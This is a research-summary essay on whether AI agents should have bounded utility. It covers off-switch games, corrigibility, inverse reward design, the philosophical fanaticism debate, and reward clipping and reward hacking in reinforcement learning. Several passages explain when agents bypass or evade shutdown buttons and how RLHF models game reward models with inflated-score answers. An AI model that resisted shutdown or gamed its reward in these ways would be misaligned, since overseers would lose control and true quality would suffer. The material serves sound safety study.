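If the assistant always waits for permission, the pair can average at most 1. The human, who doesn't know which code the assistant has, allows the code on the new system and blocks it on the old one. If the assistant instead runs old-system code immediately and asks only about new-system code, they average 1.75. So even an assistant that shares the human's goals and can ask without penalty sometimes bypasses the off switch.

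The effect of a floor depends on where it is set. If old-system code could corrupt the new system, at a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, the best policy is to discard old-system code and ask about the rest, for an average reward of 1.25. That policy is still best with a floor of −5, but with a floor of −2, every best policy has the assistant run one kind of code without asking.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. The agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but be unsure whether it would learn people's actual preferences.

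### Errors in the agent's own model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines agents whose model of the human is wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game.) In one example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. A faulty agent always takes the risky action, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50. These cases lower the human's expected result by 2.5, which is more than the 2 that the human can gain at best.

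Adding a shutdown button worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on. A bounded scale wouldn't help either. If the designer rescales the faulty scores to run from 0 to 1, shutdown scores 0 and the risky action scores 1 for both values of θ, so the agent's scale doesn't include the loss of 50.

Carey then considers an agent with hard-coded obedience to the button. The human can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives an expected result of 0.9. This fails if the agent can avoid the situation in which the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the agent shut down even when nothing is wrong, while a reward exactly equal to what it would have received by continuing leaves it willing to bypass the button for a trivial benefit. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify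 separately, not on every part of the agent's beliefs and rewards being correct.

Carey adds that a wrong prior (the credences an agent starts with) could cause the same failures. If the stakes under hypothesis 2 are real, a bounded scale amounts to the same kind of error.

### Planning for the worst case

An agent can give unlikely hypotheses more influence by not averaging over them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the goal itself. The robot infers which true goals would have made that reward function work well in the environment the designer had in mind.

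"Inverse Reward Design" describes a test in Lavaland, a gridworld in which a robot travels to a target. The designer wrote rewards for an environment of dirt and grass, but the test environment also contained lava. A robot that took the rewards literally often drove through the lava. The written rewards gave no information about lava, because any value for it would have produced the same behaviour in training. The inverse-design robot accounted for this by sampling possible reward functions and choosing the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. This greatly reduced its contact with lava, though it did less well when it relied on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target.

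The worst case, unlike the average, depends on where each reward function has its zero. In the archive, with hypothesis 2 rescaled, the lowest score of each option across the two hypotheses is:

| Zero point | Delete | Ask first | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option under each hypothesis | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leaving the files | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting the files | 0 | −0.1 | −1 |

The agent asks in the first case, is indifferent between asking and leaving in the second, and deletes in the third.

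Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways to set the zero point of the reward scale. Setting the starting position to 0 makes a very uncertain robot tend to stay where it is. Setting the average outcome in training to 0 makes the robot try to reproduce what it would have done in training, and this worked best in Lavaland. The third method adjusts each reward function for the total reward available across all routes.

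The designer's behaviour partly determines the unit. The model assumes that a designer is more likely to get a reward right when the true stakes are higher, so the written rewards give the robot some information about how much dirt and grass matter, but none about lava. How bad lava might be depends entirely on the range of values the robot considers possible at the start, so a bound on that range would determine the worst case without any evidence.

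Worst-case planning ignores the credence of the hypotheses in its sample, but credence affects which hypotheses are sampled. A hypothesis with credence 0.001 has about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 independent draws and a 63% chance among 1,000. The robot did better when it took the worst case separately at each step, because different samples could then lead it to avoid different kinds of terrain.

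The method also makes the robot avoid good surprises. It would steer around an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it steers around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, which again requires the robot to judge them worth asking.

### Preferences without a common unit

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, revisit the off-switch game with a robot that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only a best estimate of the person's utility never deferred, but robots with even a rough measure of their uncertainty did. When messages carry a penalty, Benavoli and colleagues set it relative to the utility of the status quo, and they advise people who want to keep supervising a robot not to penalize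 communication.

Choices reveal little about extreme stakes. Someone who never makes mistakes reveals only which option is better. When people sometimes choose wrongly, their error rate provides a unit for measuring how much better, because they confuse similar options more often than very different ones. But in the model used by Benavoli and colleagues, if two options' utilities differ by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, a person chooses wrongly less than once in a trillion times. A difference of a million times the noise would produce practically identical data. An agent could learn from such choices that the overseers want to keep the files, but not whether losing them would be a misfortune or a catastrophe.

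Benavoli and colleagues also question whether a person's preferences fit on one scale. Someone may care about both tidiness and preservation without having a fixed rate for trading one against the other. If a researcher forces that person to choose, the answers may vary between occasions, and a robot may take this for irrationality and stop deferring. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people call options incomparable. The robot would learn several utilities and rank one option above another only if the first does better on all of them. An archive agent that treated its two hypotheses this way would not rank deleting above leaving or the reverse, whatever the size of the numbers. It would need no common unit, but it could not settle many ordinary trade-offs by itself.

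Their last proposal concerns commands to shut down. A designer could give the robot bonus utility for obeying, but the bonus must exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth up to 1 and the bonus is 10, a robot with eleven tasks left may gain more by evading shutdown. Any finite bonus fails once there are enough tasks, and an infinite bonus makes all obedient actions equally good, so the robot can no longer choose between them.

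A bound on the total value of all tasks would remove this difficulty. If the total can't exceed 1, a bonus of 2 is enough to make certain obedience better than certain disobedience. But the bonus doesn't rule out small risks. An action that raises the chance of evading shutdown by one percentage point lowers the expected bonus by only 0.02, so the robot would take it to gain 0.03 on its tasks.

Benavoli and colleagues instead recommend a lexicographic utility, which ranks options first by whether they comply with the shutdown command and uses the tasks only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of success at the tasks can make up for any loss of compliance. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment of a certain class, and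 so proposes a similar design. That class includes environments in which the agent can tamper with its reward to receive more than twice the largest ordinary reward forever. On an enforced 0-to-1 scale, tampering could yield that much only if ordinary rewards stayed below 0.5.

Lexicographic priority brings back the problem that bounded scales were meant to solve. If "never destroy anything irreplaceable" had priority over tidying, a hypothesis with credence one in a trillion would stop the archive agent from deleting a file. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. In their example, a robot under a strict rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee because any drive risks a fatal accident. They consider shutdown more suitable for lexicographic priority because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a qualified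 pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

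## The philosophical case for and against bounded utility

Lexicographic rules and bounded scales both have serious faults, but so does every other rule for ranking gambles. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any such rule must be fanatical, timid or non-transitive.

In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. Each later swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

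| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

Each trade looks good by itself, since ten times as much life seems worth a 0.1% cut in the odds of getting it. But someone who accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night.

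A timid person refuses at least one of these trades, however many years the devil offers. For anyone who isn't timid, some payoff is always large enough to justify the next small cut in probability, and a finite number of small cuts can bring the probability from 1 down to any tiny positive number. If the person's preferences are transitive (preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C), they must prefer the last ticket to the first, which is fanaticism. The only other option is to reject transitivity and hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first.

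Under expected utility theory, the choice between fanaticism and timidity depends on whether utility has an upper limit. Without a limit, a payoff with probability p beats a certain payoff x if its utility is more than 1/p times the utility of x, and some payoff is always large enough. With a limit, the person must eventually refuse a trade. Suppose x years of life have utility x/(x + 1,000), which never reaches 1. After six trades, the person holds a ticket for a million years, with a utility of about 0.999001 if it works. The seventh trade would multiply the probability by 0.999. No number of years, not even an endless life, could make up for that, because the utility would have to exceed 1.

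Risk aversion doesn't remove the need for a bound on utility. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a function r adjusts the probabilities, so a payoff y with probability p is worth r(p)u(y). Beckstead and Thomas point out that this product can still grow without limit unless u is bounded.

### What goes wrong without a bound

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives 2 units of utility if that takes one flip, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8 and so on), so the total is infinite. If utility couldn't exceed 1,024, the expected utility would be 11.

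If utility is unbounded, a St Petersburg gamble is worth more than any of its possible prizes. Suppose a player is offered two independent St Petersburg gambles, A and B. The player would prefer A to every possible outcome of B, yet A is no better than B. This violates a principle that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance: if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better gamble.

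They show that the difficulty doesn't depend on expected utility. Under any fanatical theory, some payoff x₁ is so large that a 1/2 chance of it beats a given sure payoff, some x₂ is so large that a 1/4 chance of it beats x₁, and so on. A gamble that pays each xₙ with probability 1/2^n is then better than every prize it could pay. To avoid this result, a fanatic would have to deny that one gamble is at least as good as another whenever its outcome is at least as good in every case.

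In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) describes how a fanatic can lose money this way. The fanatic owns a St Petersburg gamble that gives one more happy life than an ordinary St Petersburg gamble in every outcome. Once the result is known, the fanatic can pay $100 to swap it for an ordinary St Petersburg gamble, and will do so because any finite result is worth less than a fresh gamble. The fanatic foresees this and pays $50 in advance to keep the original gamble and receive no further offers. Refusing every offer would have left the fanatic with the same gamble and saved the $50.

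Kosonen also notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require bounded utilities. One of them, Continuity, implies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is worse than B. If A has infinite expected utility, every mixture with any chance of A is better than B, so the axiom fails. Bounded utility is therefore the orthodox view in decision theory, though it looks odd in ethics.

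Totals that never settle may be more troublesome than infinite totals for an agent that has to calculate expected utility. Suppose the agent gives credence 1/2 to a stake of +2, 1/4 to a stake of −4, 1/8 to a stake of +8, and so on. The weighted terms are +1, −1, +1, −1, and so the running total alternates between 1 and 0. If the agent instead considers two positive stakes for every negative one, the same terms add up to infinity, so its decision would depend on the order in which it listed its hypotheses.

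In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc proved that this failure is general for an idealized agent that gives some credence to every computable environment consistent with its evidence. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge only if the function is bounded. This is because short programs can produce huge numbers, so the stakes grow faster than any reasonable credence shrinks.

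Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a related contradiction. Suppose outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on are each so much better than the last that a coin flip between Xₖ₊₁ and X₀ is better than Xₖ for certain. A gamble pays X₁ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replacing each prize with the coin flip that beats it produces a gamble that pays X₀ with probability 1/2, X₂ with probability 1/4, X₃ with probability 1/8, and so on. This is the original gamble with X₁ replaced by the inferior X₀, so improving every prize has made the gamble worse.

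Fanaticism also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of an enormously long finite life to the certainty of a shorter one. An endless life is better still, so any chance of it, however small, beats any finite life. The main reason to quit smoking would then be to slightly improve the chance of surviving until someone discovers how to live forever, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

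Beckstead and Thomas suggest that, in practice, the actions that best secure a long and flourishing future may also be the ones most likely to lead to an infinite payoff. But they describe a possible civilization in which these goals compete. Its members are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and they are right. They must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for an infinite payoff. If they were infinity-obsessed, they would probably spend almost everything on the search and continue until they were completely certain that it was hopeless.

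### What goes wrong with a bound

Near the top of a bounded scale, an agent becomes extremely averse to risk. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options that depend on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, the other 70 orders of magnitude add less than the extra second of misery takes away, so A comes out better. (The floor of the scale produces the opposite fault, the extreme risk-seeking in the example of the damaged file.)

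A defender of timidity might reply that a small cut in the chance of an enormous payoff is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 lives in 99% of wins and 999 in the other 1%. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 in the same 1% of wins. After a thousand such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. If a timid theory ranks this no higher than the original raffle, it must reject one of the changes, even though each change adds only a 0.1% risk of saving one fewer person in exchange for a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many.

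Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that such consequences are worse than fanaticism itself. It starts with a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second studies computation with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Even if the donation had only a 1 in 10^100 chance of making the difference, expected value theory would favour the research. Wilkinson admits that he finds this counterintuitive, but doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

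One of Wilkinson's arguments starts from scale independence, the principle that multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change which gamble is better. A bounded utility function violates it. Suppose x units of value have utility x/(x + 1), and compare 1 unit for certain with a 90% chance of 2 units. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 0.6 to 0.5. If both payoffs are ten times larger, the certain option has the higher expected utility, 0.91 to 0.86. Someone can keep the principle and still reject fanaticism, but he shows that they must then accept that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, no payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial payoff at the higher one.

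### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen's main objection is that if an agent adds up everyone's well-being and applies a bounded function to the total, it can prefer an option that is worse for one person and no better for anybody else.

Suppose the agent scores a total well-being of W as W/(W + 10), and Alice values her own well-being with the same function. She can have a well-being of 10 for certain, or gamble on a coin toss that gives her 30 or 5. The certain option is worth 0.5 to her and the gamble 0.54, so she prefers the gamble. By coincidence, everyone else's total well-being is 990 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever Alice does.

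| | Heads | Tails | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total well-being if Alice plays safe | 1,000 | 10 | |
| Total well-being if Alice gambles | 1,020 | 5 | |
| Agent's score if Alice plays safe | 0.9901 | 0.5 | **0.745** |
| Agent's score if Alice gambles | 0.9903 | 0.333 | **0.662** |

The agent chooses the safe option for Alice even though this is against her interests and benefits nobody else. If the coin lands heads, the world is so close to the top of the scale that her extra 20 units add almost nothing, whereas her loss of 5 counts heavily if it lands tails.

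The conflict doesn't depend on Alice's attitude to risk. Kosonen considers a gamble that raises or lowers her well-being by the same amount with equal probability. If overall utility is bounded above and below, the agent's ranking of this gamble against doing nothing must change with the amount of well-being in the background. Whichever option Alice prefers, some amount of background well-being makes the agent strictly prefer the other, and if she is indifferent, some amount makes the agent strictly prefer one of them. Kosonen concludes that this counts against combining a bounded utility function with the view that the total amount of well-being is what matters.

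### Positions in between

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) takes neither side, because the principles behind two of the best arguments for fanaticism contradict fanaticism itself. One argument is Beckstead and Thomas's case of the distant galaxy, in which a bounded function made the better choice depend on people the agent couldn't affect. The natural principle behind this argument is separability: if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when the same distant gamble is added to both.

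Russell shows that separability fails in a St Petersburg case if only the number of happy lives matters. Gamble W has a 1/2 chance of creating 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Gambles X and Y also depend on one extra coin flip. If the extra coin lands heads, X creates one life, and if it lands tails, X creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. Y does the same with heads and tails exchanged. X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on, always one fewer than W at the same odds. W is therefore better than either. By separability, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. Yet X and Y together create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, however the coins land.

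A version of separability limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still leads to fanaticism. But Russell suspects that any good reason to believe the limited version would also support the full one.

Wilkinson's argument about the ancient Indus Valley has a similar weakness. He shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism but keeps background independence must sometimes prefer a risky option to a safe one while unsure what happened in the valley, even though nothing they could learn about the valley would make the risky option better. He considers this irrational, but Russell replies that fanatics break the same rule. In Kosonen's example, the gamble with the extra life is plainly better than the ordinary gamble, yet none of its possible results is better than the ordinary gamble. The general form of the rule counts against fanaticism, and a closely related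 rule, combined with other standard axioms, supports bounded utility.

Russell also describes a bounded theory that satisfies separability. It gives the near and far parts of the world separate bounded scores and adds them up, so events in a distant galaxy no longer affect which local option is best. But a large enough loss nearby may then be impossible to offset with any improvement far away. Russell does not know which of the remaining views is true and finds all of them strange.

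In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) questions whether bounded utility delivers what its supporters want. Most real choices aren't between a certain gain and a tiny chance of a huge one. For example, a voter's preferred candidate already has a fair chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance very slightly. The intuition against fanaticism should therefore also apply to small shifts in middling probabilities. A person who holds it consistently would always prefer some sure improvement to a sufficiently small shift in probability, whatever the stakes.

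Tarsney proves that such a person's preferences form a cycle if every outcome could be better and the person prefers the better of two certain outcomes. Suppose the person ignores changes in probability of up to one in a thousand when the alternative is a sure extra year of life, and will live 1,001 years in each of 1,000 equally likely cases. A first trade adds a year in every case but takes away 1,001 years in case 1. A second does the same with case 2, and so on. The person accepts each trade because the loss affects only one case in a thousand. After 1,000 trades, the person has 1,000 years in every case, which is certainly worse than the original 1,001.

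An agent that maximizes a bounded utility function can't have circular preferences like these, so at some point it must let a tiny shift in probability outweigh a sure improvement. Tarsney's example is the risk of human extinction. If extinction is unlikely and the future will otherwise be very good, saving a life most likely improves a world that is already near the top of the scale, so it adds little utility. The agent may then prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving the life. This is the same saturation effect that skewed the choice in "Lingering doubt".

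A utility function that actually reaches its maximum matches the intuition more closely. For example, every outcome at least as good as a trillion long and happy lives could have the same utility. Capping a reward has this effect. Tarsney finds such a utility function implausible as an account of rational choice because improvements above the maximum would not matter.

Tarsney recommends incomplete preferences instead, so that an agent may have no preference between a sure gain and a long shot. In the example, the agent starts with only one preference, for 1,001 years over 1,000. Each time it accepts a trade, it commits itself to ranking the new position at least as high as the old one. By the thousandth trade, these commitments imply that its current position is at least as good as the original. The last trade would leave it with something worse than the original, so it refuses. It has avoided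 a certain loss, but it now has a 99.9% chance of living 999 years and a 0.1% chance of living 2,000. Tarsney allows that going this far could be unreasonable, but doesn't think it is clearly irrational.

### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, a different remedy for the St Petersburg gamble. Among recent philosophers, Bradley Monton argues that people should do this, and Nicholas Smith argues that they are permitted to.

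Smith argues that real agents can't calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with zero probability must also let them ignore those with a probability just above zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need the same tolerance for imprecision. If people may ignore anything below some small probability, they may also ignore anything below twice that probability, then three times, and eventually everything. Monton argues that a person lives only once and can't make enough long-shot bets for the winnings to average out. Wilkinson grants that this has some force for choices about one's own life, but replies that in ethics many people make such bets, and some of those bets will pay off.

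Supporters of ignoring small probabilities disagree widely about the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. His contemporary Condorcet chose one in 144,768, based on the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and 37. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion but thinks the right figure can vary somewhat from person to person. Whatever the threshold, an agent with unbounded utility remains fanatical about probabilities just above it. If the threshold is 0.00001, for example, the agent will still give up any certain good for a 0.000011 chance of something large enough.

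The result can also depend on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the archive agent ignores any hypothesis with credence below 0.0005. It considers a single hypothesis, with credence 0.001, that the files are irreplaceable. If it instead lists ten reasons they might be irreplaceable, each with credence 0.0001, it ignores all ten and deletes the files. A bounded scale avoids this problem because the ten small influences add up to the same total as the single hypothesis's influence.

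Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better version, called tail discounting, without endorsing it. For each option, the agent sets aside the best and worst results, up to a fixed probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. Because that probability is fixed, dividing a possibility into smaller ones no longer matters. But small changes in probability near the cut-off can still have huge effects. With a cut-off of 0.002 and the original archive scores, the agent ignores a catastrophe with credence 0.001 and values deletion at about 1. If the credence rises to 0.003, a third of the catastrophe's probability lies outside the tail, and the value of deletion falls to about −1,000.

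Kosonen adds that a trader can exploit such an agent, because combining gambles changes which chances it ignores. If the cut-off is 1%, the agent will pay for a ticket with a 1.5% chance of a large prize. But if a coin toss first decides whether it gets the ticket, the overall chance falls to 0.75%, and the agent considers the gamble worthless. Its plans before the toss therefore conflict with its choices afterwards.

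Small chances that each agent ignores can also add up across agents. In Kosonen's example, many defence systems could each try to stop an asteroid at a small cost. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, each with an independent one in 20,000 chance of success. That is half Buffon's threshold, so no operator who applies the threshold would try. If they all tried, they would have a 99.3% chance of saving the Earth.

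### Bounding a tool's score

An engineer can cap an archive program's score at 1 and still believe that each file saved matters as much as the one before. Some objections to bounded utility therefore don't apply to bounded scores. Wilkinson's argument from scale independence, for example, is about moral value, and he accepts that it is rational to value a hundredth dollar or apple less than the first, because such things are only useful for other ends. A program's score is also only useful for other ends.

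Objections to what a bounded agent does are harder to dismiss, since the program makes the same choices whatever its designer believes about value. The designer can reduce the distortion by making the scale so wide that ordinary tasks never come near the top, but this also reduces the protection from unlikely hypotheses. Suppose ordinary tasks are worth up to 10 units in total, and x units score x/(x + 1,000). The tenth unit adds only about 2% less than the first, but the tasks together take up only about 1% of the scale, so a rival hypothesis whose stakes span the whole scale needs a credence of only about 1% to outweigh them. If the constant is 10 instead of 1,000, the rival needs a credence of about a third, but the tenth unit adds less than a third as much as the first.

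For the same reason, a limit on utility helps only if it is low enough. Kosonen imagines an expected utility maximizer who accepts Satan's offer of fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth in exchange for a vanishingly small chance of creating an immense number of happy planets. This maximizer has unbounded utility, but Kosonen notes that a very high limit would lead to the same choice.

The proofs about St Petersburg gambles and convergence become relevant when an assistant writes its own hypotheses in ordinary language, because one sentence can describe stakes of any size. They don't apply to a program with a short, fixed list of outcomes that all have finite scores.

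Kosonen's objection matters in practice for a tool that serves several people, because Alice could reasonably complain that it made her worse off for nobody's benefit. The designer can avoid this case by bounding each person's score separately before adding the scores up. The other people's scores then stay the same whatever Alice does, so the tool takes the gamble she prefers. Alice could still complain if her preferences have no upper limit, because any bounded score would then misrepresent them.

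The more a tool decides, the less its designer can rely on the difference between its score and real value. If an archive program turns down a promising long shot, its overseers can pursue it themselves, provided they know about it. Overseers can't do this when a system controls most of a society's resources and acts without consulting them. The system's score then determines which of the devil's trades the society accepts, even if everyone in it believes value has no limit.

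## Clipped and squashed rewards in reinforcement learning

Engineers have bounded rewards for more than a decade, mainly to help neural networks learn rather than to guard against unlikely hypotheses. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), DeepMind researchers trained the same algorithm, with the same settings, on seven video games. The games award points on very different scales, and large rewards produce large updates that can destabilize training. The researchers therefore replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They warned that this could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

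DQN, the agent DeepMind published in 2015, clipped rewards, replacing any above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. This let one learning rate work across dozens of games, whose high scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023).

Clipping also changes which behaviour is best. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that most Atari rewards are either zero or at least 1 in size, so a clipped agent maximizes how often it scores instead of how much. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points, while a pellet is worth 10. If the agent has time to eat either one ghost or three pellets, the ghost is worth more than 50 times as much as the pellets, but after clipping the ghost earns 1 and the pellets earn 3. *Pre-training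 with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites earlier work that attributes poor results in some games to clipping.

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a replacement for clipping called Pop-Art. It normalizes the values the network learns to predict, using a running mean and standard deviation. Whenever these statistics change, it adjusts the network's last layer so that predictions in the original units stay the same. Because rewards aren't clipped, the ghost keeps its full value. Overall performance was no worse than with clipping.

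Pop-Art has a different kind of bound. If each new observation has a weight of 1 in 10,000 in the running statistics, no normalized value can exceed 100 in size, however large the reward. This limits how far one surprising reward can disturb the network, but not how much that reward can eventually influence the agent's choices.

### What replaced clipping

Later Atari agents mostly used a squashing function, which shrinks large numbers much more than small ones. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this as the dominant method for unclipped rewards, up to and including the leading agent of the time, Agent57. The function is

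h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small constant. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), uses a logarithm instead: symlog(z) = sign(z) ln(|z| + 1).

| Original value | Clipped | Square root (without εz) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 39 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 999 | 13.8 |

Both functions preserve the order of values, and neither has an upper limit. The agents convert predictions back to the original units when needed, because squashing is meant to make the numbers easier to learn.

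Squashing would reduce an unlikely hypothesis's influence if a designer applied it to each hypothesis's scores before adding them up. In the original archive example, the square root shrinks the loss of 1,000,000 to 999. The total score is then −0.59 for deleting and 0.38 for asking, so the agent still asks. With the logarithm, the totals are 0.68 for deleting and 0.64 for asking, so it deletes. But even with the logarithm, the agent would go back to asking if the loss exceeded about 2 × 10^22.

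### Training on human feedback

Rewards for language models often come from a network instead of a game. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first fine-tune a model on good example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the engineers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. If the reward model gives answers a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers a is

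1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, a lead of 2 means 88%, and a lead of 5 means 99.3%. Only differences between scores matter, so the scale has no natural zero, top or bottom.

Next, the engineers train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They usually measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the trained model's answers of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Training maximizes the average score minus β times this divergence. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score.

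*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, while the user values the replies at 1 and 2. With β = 1, training on these values raises the neutral reply's share to only 23%. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%. The size of the rewards therefore matters even when the ranking stays the same, because it determines how far the model drifts from its original behavior.

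In practice, engineers approximate this solution with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. A second network, the critic, predicts the total reward to expect at each point in the answer. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward, and the update makes words with a positive advantage more likely. PPO limits how far one update can change a word's probability, but many updates can add up to a large change.

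### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

A reward model learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. Training then searches for answers with exceptional scores, some of which score so high only because the reward model overrates them. Suppose true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 4 points above average will then be only 2 points above average in quality, on average, and the other 2 points will be error.

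Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, observed this loss of reliability directly. They used their reward model to calculate the probability that an answer would beat one from the starting model. Up to about 0.8, this probability roughly matched the win rate measured by another language model acting as judge. Above 0.8, which corresponds to a reward lead of only 1.4 points, the relationship weakened.

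Training without a bound pushed the model far into this region. When a user asked for introduction and overview slides on chip design in aerospace, it replied with nonsense full of technical terms. When another asked it to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, it described Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

The drift penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the model close to answers the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. The result depends on whether X is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function.

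In that case, a model can raise its average score by any amount with almost no drift. It gives its usual answers nearly all the time and, on rare occasions, one whose score is inflated by an enormous error. For example, if the model changes so that a share 10/t of its answers score above t, its average score rises by about 10 or more. The table compares the drift this requires when the original chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e^(−t), which is not.

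| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the required drift shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. As in Pascal's mugging, a tiny chance of an enormous score can dominate the average. The average score can therefore grow without limit while true quality stays at the starting model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

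If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality is unbounded, relaxing the penalty improves true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to a bell curve. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores, but using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

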